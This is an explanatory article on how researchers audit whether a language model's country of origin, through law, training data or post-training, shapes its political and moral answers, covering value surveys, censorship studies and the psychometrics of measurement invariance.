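# Measuring how a language model's country of origin shapes its political positions and values

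## Background: language models, value surveys and why country comparisons are hard

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies in several countries build such models, and the models often answer political and moral questions differently. Researchers audit these differences by giving the same questions to models from different countries and comparing the answers. An audit may find an origin imprint, a difference that arises because one country's laws, media or institutions shaped the model, and that remains when the auditor holds language, wording and answer format fixed. It may also produce a measurement artefact, a difference in scores that comes from how the auditor asked the questions or scored the answers and doesn't reflect a difference in what the auditor set out to measure.

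In two audits of Chinese and American models, country of origin seemed to matter very little to the values measured by questionnaires but a great deal to positions on geopolitical disputes. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave value questionnaires to ten models from each country, and all twenty answered more like American people than like Chinese people. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on disputes between the United States and China, models leaned towards the country that built them.

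### How developers build a model and how auditors reach it

Developers build a model in two stages. They first train it to predict a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that control how it turns input into output. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one questionnaire item, it may write the next item instead of an answer. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues and on ratings of its answers. This training determines which requests the model declines and what tone it takes on contested subjects. A country can influence the model at either stage, through the text that developers collect or through the people who judge the answers and the rules they apply.

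Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines, but they seldom publish the training text. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), describes how the GSA, a large US federal buyer, now distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. An open-weight model has public weights but no public training code or data, while a fully open model also comes with its code and data sets. An auditor can therefore ask an open-weight model anything but cannot look up which newspapers or encyclopaedias it was trained on.

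Other developers keep the model on their own servers and let users access it through a website or a programming interface. They can add filters that screen questions before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. To an outsider, a refusal from a filter looks the same as one from the weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, whereas one trained into the weights is present in every copy of the model. Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, so an audit of one needs to state when it was carried out.

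Two settings affect how the same model answers the same question. One is the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. A chatbot's operator normally writes it, and the user never sees it, but auditors who access the model through a programming interface write their own. Haslett and colleagues used it to tell the model to answer with only a number and, in some runs, to tell it that it came from China or the USA.

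The other setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answer is. A model computes a score z for every candidate next word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that on a five-point question the answer "4" has a score of 2, "5" has a score of 1, and the other answers score so low that their probabilities are negligible. The model answers 4 about 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, about 88 per cent at T = 0.5, and every time as T approaches 0. An auditor who asks once at T = 1 would therefore record a 5 about 27 per cent of the time.

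Haslett and colleagues dealt with this by asking each question 20 times and averaging the answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran downloaded models at temperature 0 for their baseline but left hosted models at the provider's default. The Chinese models in their panel were all small and downloaded, and the strongest American ones were hosted, so those two groups differ in size and temperature as well as country.

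### The questionnaires that auditors borrow

Many audits use questionnaires that survey researchers designed for people, because auditors can then compare the model's answers with thousands of human answers from known countries.

The World Values Survey is a long-running international survey of beliefs and values, and its seventh wave has 290 items. One block of 19 items asks respondents how justifiable they find actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Haslett and colleagues used only this block, for which they had answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Some other parts of the survey, including questions on security and political regimes, have no Chinese answers. Researchers therefore can't use the survey to compare models with Chinese respondents on some of the subjects where one would most expect a state to have an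 influence.

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map condenses answers to ten questions into a single point on a chart. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance and participation. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion and deference, to secular-rational values. Eight of the ten questions cover the importance of God in the respondent's life, happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, national pride, homosexuality and abortion. The other two are indices that each combine several answers.

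The coordinates come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers along which countries differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad computed these components from the average answers of 88 countries, then rescaled the first two to fit the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. They placed each model on the map by applying the same weights to its ten answers. This calculation produces a point for any ten numbers, even if a respondent's answers do not fit the pattern of correlations among countries' answers.

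In 2023, Durmus and colleagues were among the first to compare models with human survey samples. They found that gaps between the two persisted even when the prompt told the model to answer for a particular country. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the cultural map, where the models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) is narrower, with 36 statements on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One of the loyalty statements is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country."

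### What a score measures

That statement is an item, and loyalty is the construct, which is what a set of items is meant to measure. A respondent's level of loyalty is a latent trait, meaning one that can't be observed directly. Researchers estimate it from several items because the answer to any single item also depends on other things. For example, a loyal citizen might give the statement about children a low rating because they dislike schools that teach patriotism. For a model, "latent trait" can mean just a stable tendency to answer in a certain way, without implying that the model has convictions.

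Reliability is the consistency of a score over repeated measurements. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a stable part S and random error E, and reliability is the share of the variance between respondents that comes from S, Var(S) / Var(X). Suppose the loyalty scores of a panel of models have a variance of 0.50, of which 0.20 is random error that appears when an auditor asks the same model the same questions again. Reliability is then 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6, and the other 40% of the observed variance between models is random error.

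Validity is whether the score measures the construct at all. A model that answers 5 to all 36 statements is perfectly consistent and gets the highest possible mark for loyalty, equality and purity, but an auditor learns only that it picks 5. The stable part in the formula includes every lasting habit of the respondent, relevant or not. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. An instrument that passed both tests with people has to pass them again with models, because the earlier evidence is about a different kind of respondent.

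### Why auditors expect an imprint

Chinese law directly regulates what language models output. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities (Article 14). Services capable of shaping public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state (Article 17). These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover research models or products offered only abroad.

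*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a later national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must filter all training data. At least 90 per cent of sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, the first of which is breaches of socialist core values. The standard defines that output as what the model itself produces before any other processing, so developers could not meet the 90 per cent threshold just by filtering the finished service. This gives them a reason to change the model's weights.

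The same standard's testing guidance calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not refuse, the latter on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". An auditor who counts only refusals would miss any changes the developer has made to the answers. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, found guidelines in an earlier standard on how to answer questions about the country's political system and history. In its preface to the 2025 standard, CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures on an industry that releases new models so quickly.

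China's regulator continues to put pressure on AI services. According to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie services have tightened their review of training and output content. The regulator's campaign targeted false information, vulgar or violent material, impersonation and harm to minors, so it is weak evidence of political tuning.

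The United States government puts pressure on developers through purchasing. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December, directed agencies to write these principles into contracts. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order cites DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma, a phrase that the memorandum leaves out.

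Agencies may also ask a vendor where any training abroad took place, and which changes it made to satisfy a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". This wording covers U.S. state governments as well as foreign governments such as China's. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have not all carried it out in the same way. In a letter, the Department of Energy (2026) treats enforcement of both principles as an obligation. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, was less strict in a clause effective from 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the ban on partisan judgments and requires only "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, though the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content"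 and suspend its use at any time. A day later, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and sent them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

These American rules apply only to what the government buys, whereas the Chinese ones cover every service open to the mainland public. The American rules are also too recent to explain much of the existing evidence. The American models that Haslett and colleagues tested all came out before the executive order. The Chinese models came out after the Interim Measures took effect but before the 2025 standard did.

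Russia has chosen a third route, through state approval of domestic models. On 8 July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, both of which must comply with Russian law and the country's traditional moral and spiritual values. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that those requirements start on 1 March 2027, and that existing systems that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) notes that the bill still needed the upper house's approval and the president's signature. The requirement therefore cannot explain any findings from audits of Russian models so far.

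Developers in different countries also differ in more than the laws they work under. Liu and colleagues observe that a model's origin combines the regulatory environment with training data, architecture and post-training choices, so a gap between Chinese and American models cannot by itself show that regulation caused it. For Russian models, even the country label is doubtful. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems build on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), and Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* explains that a "national" model may lawfully contain foreign components under an open licence. If a Russian company post-trains a foreign base model, an auditor who labels the result "Russian" is testing the work of two countries.

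## What counts as an imprint of a country of origin

To count as an origin imprint, a difference in political positions or values must exist because of one country's laws, media or institutions. An auditor can use this rule to decide what to attribute to Russia when a Russian company builds on a foreign model.

Because an imprint is a difference, it depends on which models are compared. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how much one model's answers differed from those of a set of baseline models. They note that most of their baselines came from Western developers, and that Eastern ones could have given different results. An answer that every model gives can't be an imprint of any country, even when the subject is China. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects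 sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an American model, censored about 83 per cent of them, because many asked for something harmful. An auditor who tested only a Chinese model on that set would mistake ordinary safety rules for political control.

Saying that a model gives certain answers because of its country of origin implies that the same developer, under another country's conditions, would have produced a model with different answers. Nobody can run that comparison as an experiment, so auditors use a label in place of the cause. Liu and colleagues label a model by its developer's headquarters, while Nguyen and Ahmad group models by the region each one is meant to serve. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, describe origin as "a proxy for wider contextual factors".

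An imprint may appear in only some languages. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. If American models answer the same questions freely in Chinese, the difference between their answers and Kimi's may be an imprint, and an auditor who tests only in English will miss it.

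### Four things that resemble an imprint

Many models change their answers with the language of the prompt, wherever their developers are based. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports how often models framed images in line with the Chinese state's position. Chinese models did so in 7.1 per cent of trials in English and 18.7 per cent in Chinese, and the other models in 1.6 and 6.4 per cent. An auditor who tested the Chinese models in Chinese and the others in English would report a gap of 17.1 points. With both groups prompted in Chinese, the gap is 12.3 points. The difference of 4.8 points is the amount by which the non-Chinese models' rate rises when they are prompted in Chinese instead of English. For the same reason, an auditor can't detect an origin effect by comparing one model's Chinese and English answers, as the web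 page *Model Audit* does with a panel of AI judges.

A default towards English-language culture can also be mistaken for an imprint. Haslett and colleagues scored how similar each model's answers to World Values Survey items were to each respondent's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Similarity was 0.30 lower for Chinese respondents than for American ones, and this gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models. Only the 0.03 could be an origin imprint, since models from both countries share the rest of the gap. An auditor who tested only American models might attribute the whole gap to their American origin.

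Sometimes a difference between models comes from a single company rather than its country. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 50 questions on subjects awkward for Meta to Meta's chatbot and to other models. The chatbot's answers stood out in nearly every category, but those of Llama 4, the open-weight model behind it, did not. The chatbot also differed from Anthropic's Claude, which is American too, so American conditions in general can't explain its answers. But if a company shapes a model's answers to comply with the law, the result does count as an imprint of the country, even if competitors comply less thoroughly.

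Filters in a hosted service are harder to classify, because they may well result from a country's law. Chinese developers must maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. But a filter built on that list isn't in the model's weights, so an auditor should report it as a finding about the service and reserve "origin imprint" for the model.

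Tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, show how easily an auditor can misjudge whether censorship comes from a model's weights or from a filter on its website. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked R1 100 questions on China-sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own website and again through Amazon's cloud. Only the website's answers differed noticeably from those of other models, which suggests a filter. Yet Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that other models did not treat as unsafe, and they found the same behaviour in the downloadable weights. The two results are compatible because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that triggered censorship. Their collection proves that the weights contain restrictions but can't show how often an ordinary question triggers one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship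 as something that further training can reduce, but not as a layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model.

### The values of a people and the positions of a government

"China's values" can mean the average views of people in China or the positions of the Chinese government. In an invented country, the citizens and the government disagree about the courts and, less sharply, about an island that a neighbour also claims. The table gives agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 10.

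| Statement | Citizens' average | Government | Model P | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts should be able to overrule the government | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| The disputed island is ours | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Children should respect their parents | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Model P matches the citizens exactly and is on average 3.3 points from the government. Model G is 3 points from the citizens and 0.3 from the government. An auditor with survey data would conclude that only P has the country's values, while an auditor with a list of official positions would conclude that only G does. The statement about parents doesn't distinguish the models.

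Haslett and colleagues used the survey meaning, and their results show a weakness of national averages. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents. Researchers disagree about whether nations are the right unit for values. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. Country explained about as much of the difference in how well the models matched respondents as 15 social characteristics, including education and income, did together. Country and these characteristics combined explained substantially more than either did alone.

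Other auditors measure closeness to the government. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would find positive, or favours government authority. A model that favours government authority in every country could also meet the last criterion. Ozerov found that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. That answer differs from the government's position, but without a survey of Chinese opinion on the question, we can't tell whether it also differs from the public's.

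An imprint of a country of origin may not match that country's official positions. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused requests to help organise collective action more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. An auditor who scored only agreement with official positions would miss this difference.

### Hard cases

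A Chinese open-weight model that an American firm trains further and hosts can still have a Chinese imprint, because moving it to another server removes only the filters. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, that derivatives keep the original model's training and behaviour with no disclosure of where it came from.

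Whether a derivative keeps the original model's imprint depends on what the new owner trains it on. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support, which gives it little reason to alter political answers. Perplexity AI set out to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship from DeepSeek-R1, and its page for the resulting model, *R1 1776*, describes a test set of over 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. The American company CTGT found that derivatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot models don't always keep the originals' censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. An auditor can check a particular derivative by asking it and the original the same questions, but should put it in neither country's group when comparing countries.

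A Chinese model trained partly on an American model's outputs, through a technique called distillation, is still a Chinese model, but it makes a null result ambiguous. If it answers like an American model, Chinese conditions may have had no effect, or distillation may have hidden the effect. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models on a large scale.

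Arbabi and Kerschbaum showed that training on a Chinese model's answers can also shift an American model's answers. They trained Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, with R1 supplying between 25 and 100 per cent. The larger R1's share, the further the model's answers on China-sensitive questions moved from those of other models. How much a distilled model picks up on political subjects probably depends on whether the answers it is trained on cover those subjects, so a developer who copies only answers about mathematics and programming may import few opinions.

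If an American model writes more favourably about China when a user writes in Chinese, that is a language effect. Lim and Röttger asked models to write about political issues. The share of GPT-4o-mini's texts that were wholly favourable to the China-related issue in the prompt rose from 6.0 per cent in English to 22.1 per cent in Chinese. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 10.9 to 30.2 per cent. An auditor looking for an imprint would compare the two models' figures for Chinese prompts, 30.2 and 22.1 per cent.

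The Chinese state may still be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) describes research in which several American models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A government can thus influence models through their training text, even if it has no power to regulate them. Because these models are American, the Chinese influence on them would count as an imprint only if the term covered every effect a country has on any model.

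Nguyen and Ahmad describe AceGPT as a model built jointly by Saudi and Chinese institutions for Arabic speakers, and they place it in the Middle East and North Africa group. Liu and colleagues label models by headquarters, which gives no single answer for AceGPT. A difference in its scores can therefore count as the imprint of one country only if the auditor also has closely matched models from Saudi Arabia alone and China alone. Without those models, auditors should leave AceGPT out of country comparisons. Because its label depends entirely on the coding rule, they should choose that rule before they see the scores.

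Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had models choose between countries in invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Yi 1.5, from another Chinese developer, 01.AI, leaned against China at about 2 to 1, though the researchers couldn't distinguish this result from neutrality. Qwen may still carry an imprint of its country of origin, but the two results together are evidence against the claim that Chinese models in general favour China.

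National conditions could have affected Yi despite the opposite leanings, since it might have leaned further from China had its developer worked elsewhere. The target market may also matter, as *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found a division between internationally and domestically focused Chinese models. What counts as an imprint depends on whether the claim is about one developer or the country.

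### From different scores to a national imprint

Auditors who conclude that a country's models carry its imprint rely on five premises, whether or not they list them:

1. The models' scores differ.
2. The items mean the same to both groups of models.
3. The difference does not come from language, response style, random noise or missing answers.
4. Nothing else that differs between the models explains it.
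5. It holds for the country's developers in general.

Equal scores would refute premise 1 but would not rule out an imprint, because differences on separate items can cancel out. For example, one model might be more favourable to the state than another on territorial questions and less favourable on family policy, and still get the same total.

Premise 2 fails if a question measures different things in the two groups. For example, a question about "respect for authority" might measure attitudes toward parents and teachers in models from one country, but toward police and ministers in models from the other. The warning sign is that the groups' answers still differ when the auditor compares models with the same level of the trait the question is meant to measure.

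An auditor could refute premise 3 by finding that the gap closes when both groups get the questions in the same language, when the questions are reworded or repeated, or when refusals are taken into account instead of dropped. The auditor can also check for a response style by asking a question and its opposite. Bladon and Bent asked which of two countries had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country has to change its answer, so naming the same country both times shows only a habit. Their main analysis kept 31 of the 79 scenarios, those in which answers changed in at least 70 per cent of the combinations of model and language.

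Premise 4 has many possible alternatives, and each predicts a different pattern. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. They reasoned that if Chinese-language training text explained the whole gap in refusals, switching a model from English to Chinese should affect refusals as much as switching from a foreign model to a Chinese one. If commercial aims or technical weakness explained the gap, it should be just as wide on the 30 less sensitive questions.

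General caution is another possible explanation for a model's refusals. Liu and colleagues tested it by changing only the city names and the word for the government in a request, so that the same activity took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country. A model that is merely cautious should refuse all three versions equally often. If it refuses them at different rates, the difference could still have a cause that nobody has tested. Pan and Xu warn that their own comparison does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

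Premise 5 fails if models from other developers in the same country, tested in the same way, show no difference or the opposite difference. Testing more versions of one company's model can't establish the premise, because they share that company's data and decisions. Bladon and Bent criticise earlier studies for treating "Chinese-developed LLM" as a single kind of model. If only this premise fails, the auditor's finding still applies to the developers tested, but not to their country.

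## Measurement invariance: when scores from different groups can be compared

An auditor who compares the average scores of Chinese and American models assumes that the same answer indicates the same level of the trait in both groups. Survey researchers make this assumption whenever they compare countries, and they have a standard test for it, which they call a test of measurement invariance. The test needs hundreds of separate respondents in each group, far more than the ten or so models per country that auditors compare, but part of the reasoning behind it applies to models too.

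### How an answer depends on the trait

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the answer to a questionnaire item with a linear equation:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

X_i is the answer to item i, and ξ is the respondent's level on the latent trait. The intercept α_i is the expected answer for a respondent whose trait level is zero. The loading λ_i is how many points the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and it equals Cov(X_i, ξ) / Var(ξ). The error term ε_i contains everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero.

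In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith defined an instrument as invariant if F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every trait level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of answers. This means that if we already know a respondent's trait level, knowing their group doesn't help predict their answers. The groups can still differ in the trait itself. For example, Chinese models could support state authority far more than American ones, and the instrument would still be invariant if Chinese and American models with equal support had the same distribution of answers.

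Suppose two groups of models have the same trait level, 0.5, and an item has a loading of 0.8 in both. Its intercept is 3.0 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The expected answers are 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4 and 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.8. The auditor finds a gap of 0.4 points even though the trait doesn't differ.

The auditor sees only the scores of 3.4 and 3.8, which would also appear if both intercepts were 3.0 and the second group's trait level were 1.0. With several items, the two explanations predict different patterns. A higher trait level raises the expected answer to every item in proportion to its loading, while a higher intercept raises the expected answer only to its own item. The table shows expected answers to four items, each with a loading of 0.8 and a group 1 intercept of 3.0.

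| Item | Group 1 | Group 2 if its trait is 0.5 higher | Group 2 if only item A's intercept is 0.4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| D | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

If all four intercepts were 0.4 higher, the answers would match the middle column exactly, and no analysis of these items could distinguish the bias from a real difference. A habit of agreeing with every statement has this effect when agreement always counts towards the trait. A questionnaire can therefore pass an invariance test and still be biased.

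### Three levels of invariance and how researchers test them

Researchers usually distinguish three levels, as does Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, a study of one of the best-known value indices.

Configural invariance requires only that the same items load on the same traits in every group. It would fail if a statement about teaching children loyalty reflected loyalty in one group but not in the other. When it holds, a researcher can say that the groups' answers have a similar structure, but can't yet compare their scores.

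Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit change in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare how widely the trait varies and how strongly it correlates with other traits. Without metric invariance, groups with the same trait level can score differently on an item, and which group scores higher can depend on that level. For example, if an item has an intercept of 3.0 in both groups but loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, then at a trait level of 1.5 the first group scores 4.2 and the second 3.6. At a level of −1, the first group scores 2.2 and the second 2.6.

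Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare group averages. Meredith's definition is stricter because it also covers the error terms, but survey researchers generally accept scalar invariance as sufficient. Most claims that one country's models are more traditional or more deferential than another's compare averages, so they require scalar invariance.

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which trait, and software estimates the loadings. If two items share one trait, the equation implies that their covariance is λ_i λ_j Var(ξ), so the software can compare the model's implied covariances with those in the data. It first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with loadings held equal across groups, then with both loadings and intercepts held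 equal. Each restriction normally worsens the fit somewhat, and the researcher has to judge whether the loss is too large.

Two indices guide this judgment. Both start from χ², a measure of the total mismatch between model and data, and subtract the degrees of freedom, df, which is roughly the mismatch expected by chance. The remainder is the excess mismatch. The comparative fit index is CFI = 1 − (χ²_M − df_M) / (χ²_0 − df_0), where M is the model under test and 0 is a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. If the excess is 1,000 for the baseline and 80 for the tested model, CFI is 0.92. The root mean square error of approximation, RMSEA = √[(χ²_M − df_M) / (df_M (N − 1))], divides the tested model's excess by its degrees of freedom and by N − 1, where N is the sample size, and takes the square root.

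Researchers commonly ask for a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, though some accept a CFI of 0.90. To compare one level with the next, Sokolov uses Chen's 2007 rule for samples above 300, under which invariance fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and RMSEA also rises by more than 0.015. A significance test on the change in χ² is less useful, because in a large survey it rejects models over trivial differences.

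### What researchers do when the test fails

Full scalar invariance is rare in surveys of many countries. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the loadings or intercepts of the non-invariant items differ between groups and compares the groups on the remaining items. The 1989 paper that introduced the idea said that two invariant items per construct are enough, although later simulations cast doubt on that. In the last column of the table above, freeing item A's intercept leaves B, C and D, which correctly show no difference in the trait. But the researcher needs some reason to trust B, C and D more than A, and the data alone can't provide it.

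The alignment method automates this choice. It starts from the configural model and finds the group trait averages that leave most items with almost no difference and a few with large ones, by minimising a sum in which each difference counts roughly as its square root. For the last column of the table, if the groups have equal traits, the intercept differences are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. If the difference in raw averages is instead attributed entirely to the trait, group 2's trait level is 0.125 higher and the intercept differences are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The square roots of the sizes of these differences add up to 0.63 in the first case and 1.50 in the second, so the method selects equal traits. It would give the wrong answer if three of the four items shared a bias, because it assumes that most items are unbiased.

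A third remedy, approximate invariance, requires the measurement model's parameters to be nearly equal across groups instead of exactly equal. The researcher assumes in advance that the differences are small. For example, a variance of 0.01 puts 95 per cent of them within about 0.2 points of zero. If the model then fits, the researcher treats the groups' averages as comparable.

### Human value surveys often fail

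Auditors who place language models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map rely on axes that have failed tests of measurement invariance among people. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested both axes on World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. According to Sokolov, they concluded that the survey's value orientations are mostly not comparable across nations, outside a few rich Western societies. When they tried to fit the statistical model to all 98 countries at once, the software found no solution. Rudnev (2016) describes the same experience with the self-expression index in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*

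Sokolov examined a later, related index, the index of emancipative values. It combines twelve items into four components: personal autonomy, gender equality, the people's voice in decisions, and "choice", which covers acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Alemán and Woods had tested a shortened version in four of the ten "cultural zones", three of them represented by only one country each. Sokolov tested all ten zones, and the index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, insignificant or below 0.3. In five zones, the software could reach a solution only after he dropped the item on protecting free speech.

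Only "choice" did better. Its three items belong to the same block of questions about what is justifiable that Haslett and colleagues gave to Chinese and American models. On the strict test, Sokolov found a CFI of 1.000 for the configural model, 0.911 with equal loadings and 0.557 with equal intercepts. The first figure is uninformative because a model with one trait and three items has as many free parameters as variances and covariances to explain, so it always fits perfectly. The other two figures are clear failures. Under approximate invariance, "choice" passed across the ten zones. Across individual countries, it passed outright in four of the survey's six waves. In one of the remaining waves it passed once Sokolov freed the item on homosexuality, and in the other it passed only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

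In several Muslim countries, answers about homosexuality were only weakly related to answers about abortion and divorce. Sokolov points out that Islamic law treats homosexuality as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances, so people there may well hold separate attitudes to them. He therefore doesn't regard the weak relationship as a flaw in the survey. A failed invariance test can reflect a real difference between groups that a single total score can't show.

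The failures also measurably affected conclusions. Countries with higher "choice" scores tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country. This correlation held but weakened from −0.50 with raw country averages to −0.44 with averages that Sokolov had adjusted for measurement bias.

### Do failed tests matter?

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who developed these indices, rejected the test itself. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they proposed judging an index by its links to other measures, such as democracy or economic development, instead of by how closely its items correlate within a country. They reported that their indices explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in many such measures across about 100 countries. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence discard constructs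 with strong external links.

Their case depends partly on a distinction between two kinds of index. In a reflective index, the trait causes the answers, as in the equation for X_i, so the items should correlate and any one of them could stand in for another. In a formative index, the items define the construct: η = τ + Σ γ_i y_i + δ, where η is the construct, y_i the items, γ_i their weights, τ a constant and δ a remainder. A cost-of-living index is formative because rent and bread prices both belong in it even if they don't rise together, and dropping rent would change what it measures. Welzel and Inglehart regard emancipative values as formative, so weak correlations between the items would not be a defect.

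Some scores in model audits are formative too. If an auditor counts how many of a government's official positions a model repeats, the list of positions defines the score, and a model may repeat the position on Taiwan but not the one on exchange rates. Factor analysis is then the wrong test. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, accepts this for constructs whose definition doesn't require correlated items. The auditor still has to justify the list and the weights, and to show that each question has the same meaning for both groups of models.

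Sokolov doubts that emancipative values are such a construct, because the index's inventors had earlier validated it with factor analysis and their theory says that prosperity changes the values of individuals, who then press for democracy. He also shows that the total can hide which component matters. The full index explained 69 per cent of the variation in a measure of effective democracy across countries, but two of its components, "choice" and "equality", together explained 66 per cent. Strong correlations between country averages do not show that the scores are comparable, because a bias that affects every answer in a country also affects the correlations. In one of his simulations, such a bias doubled them.

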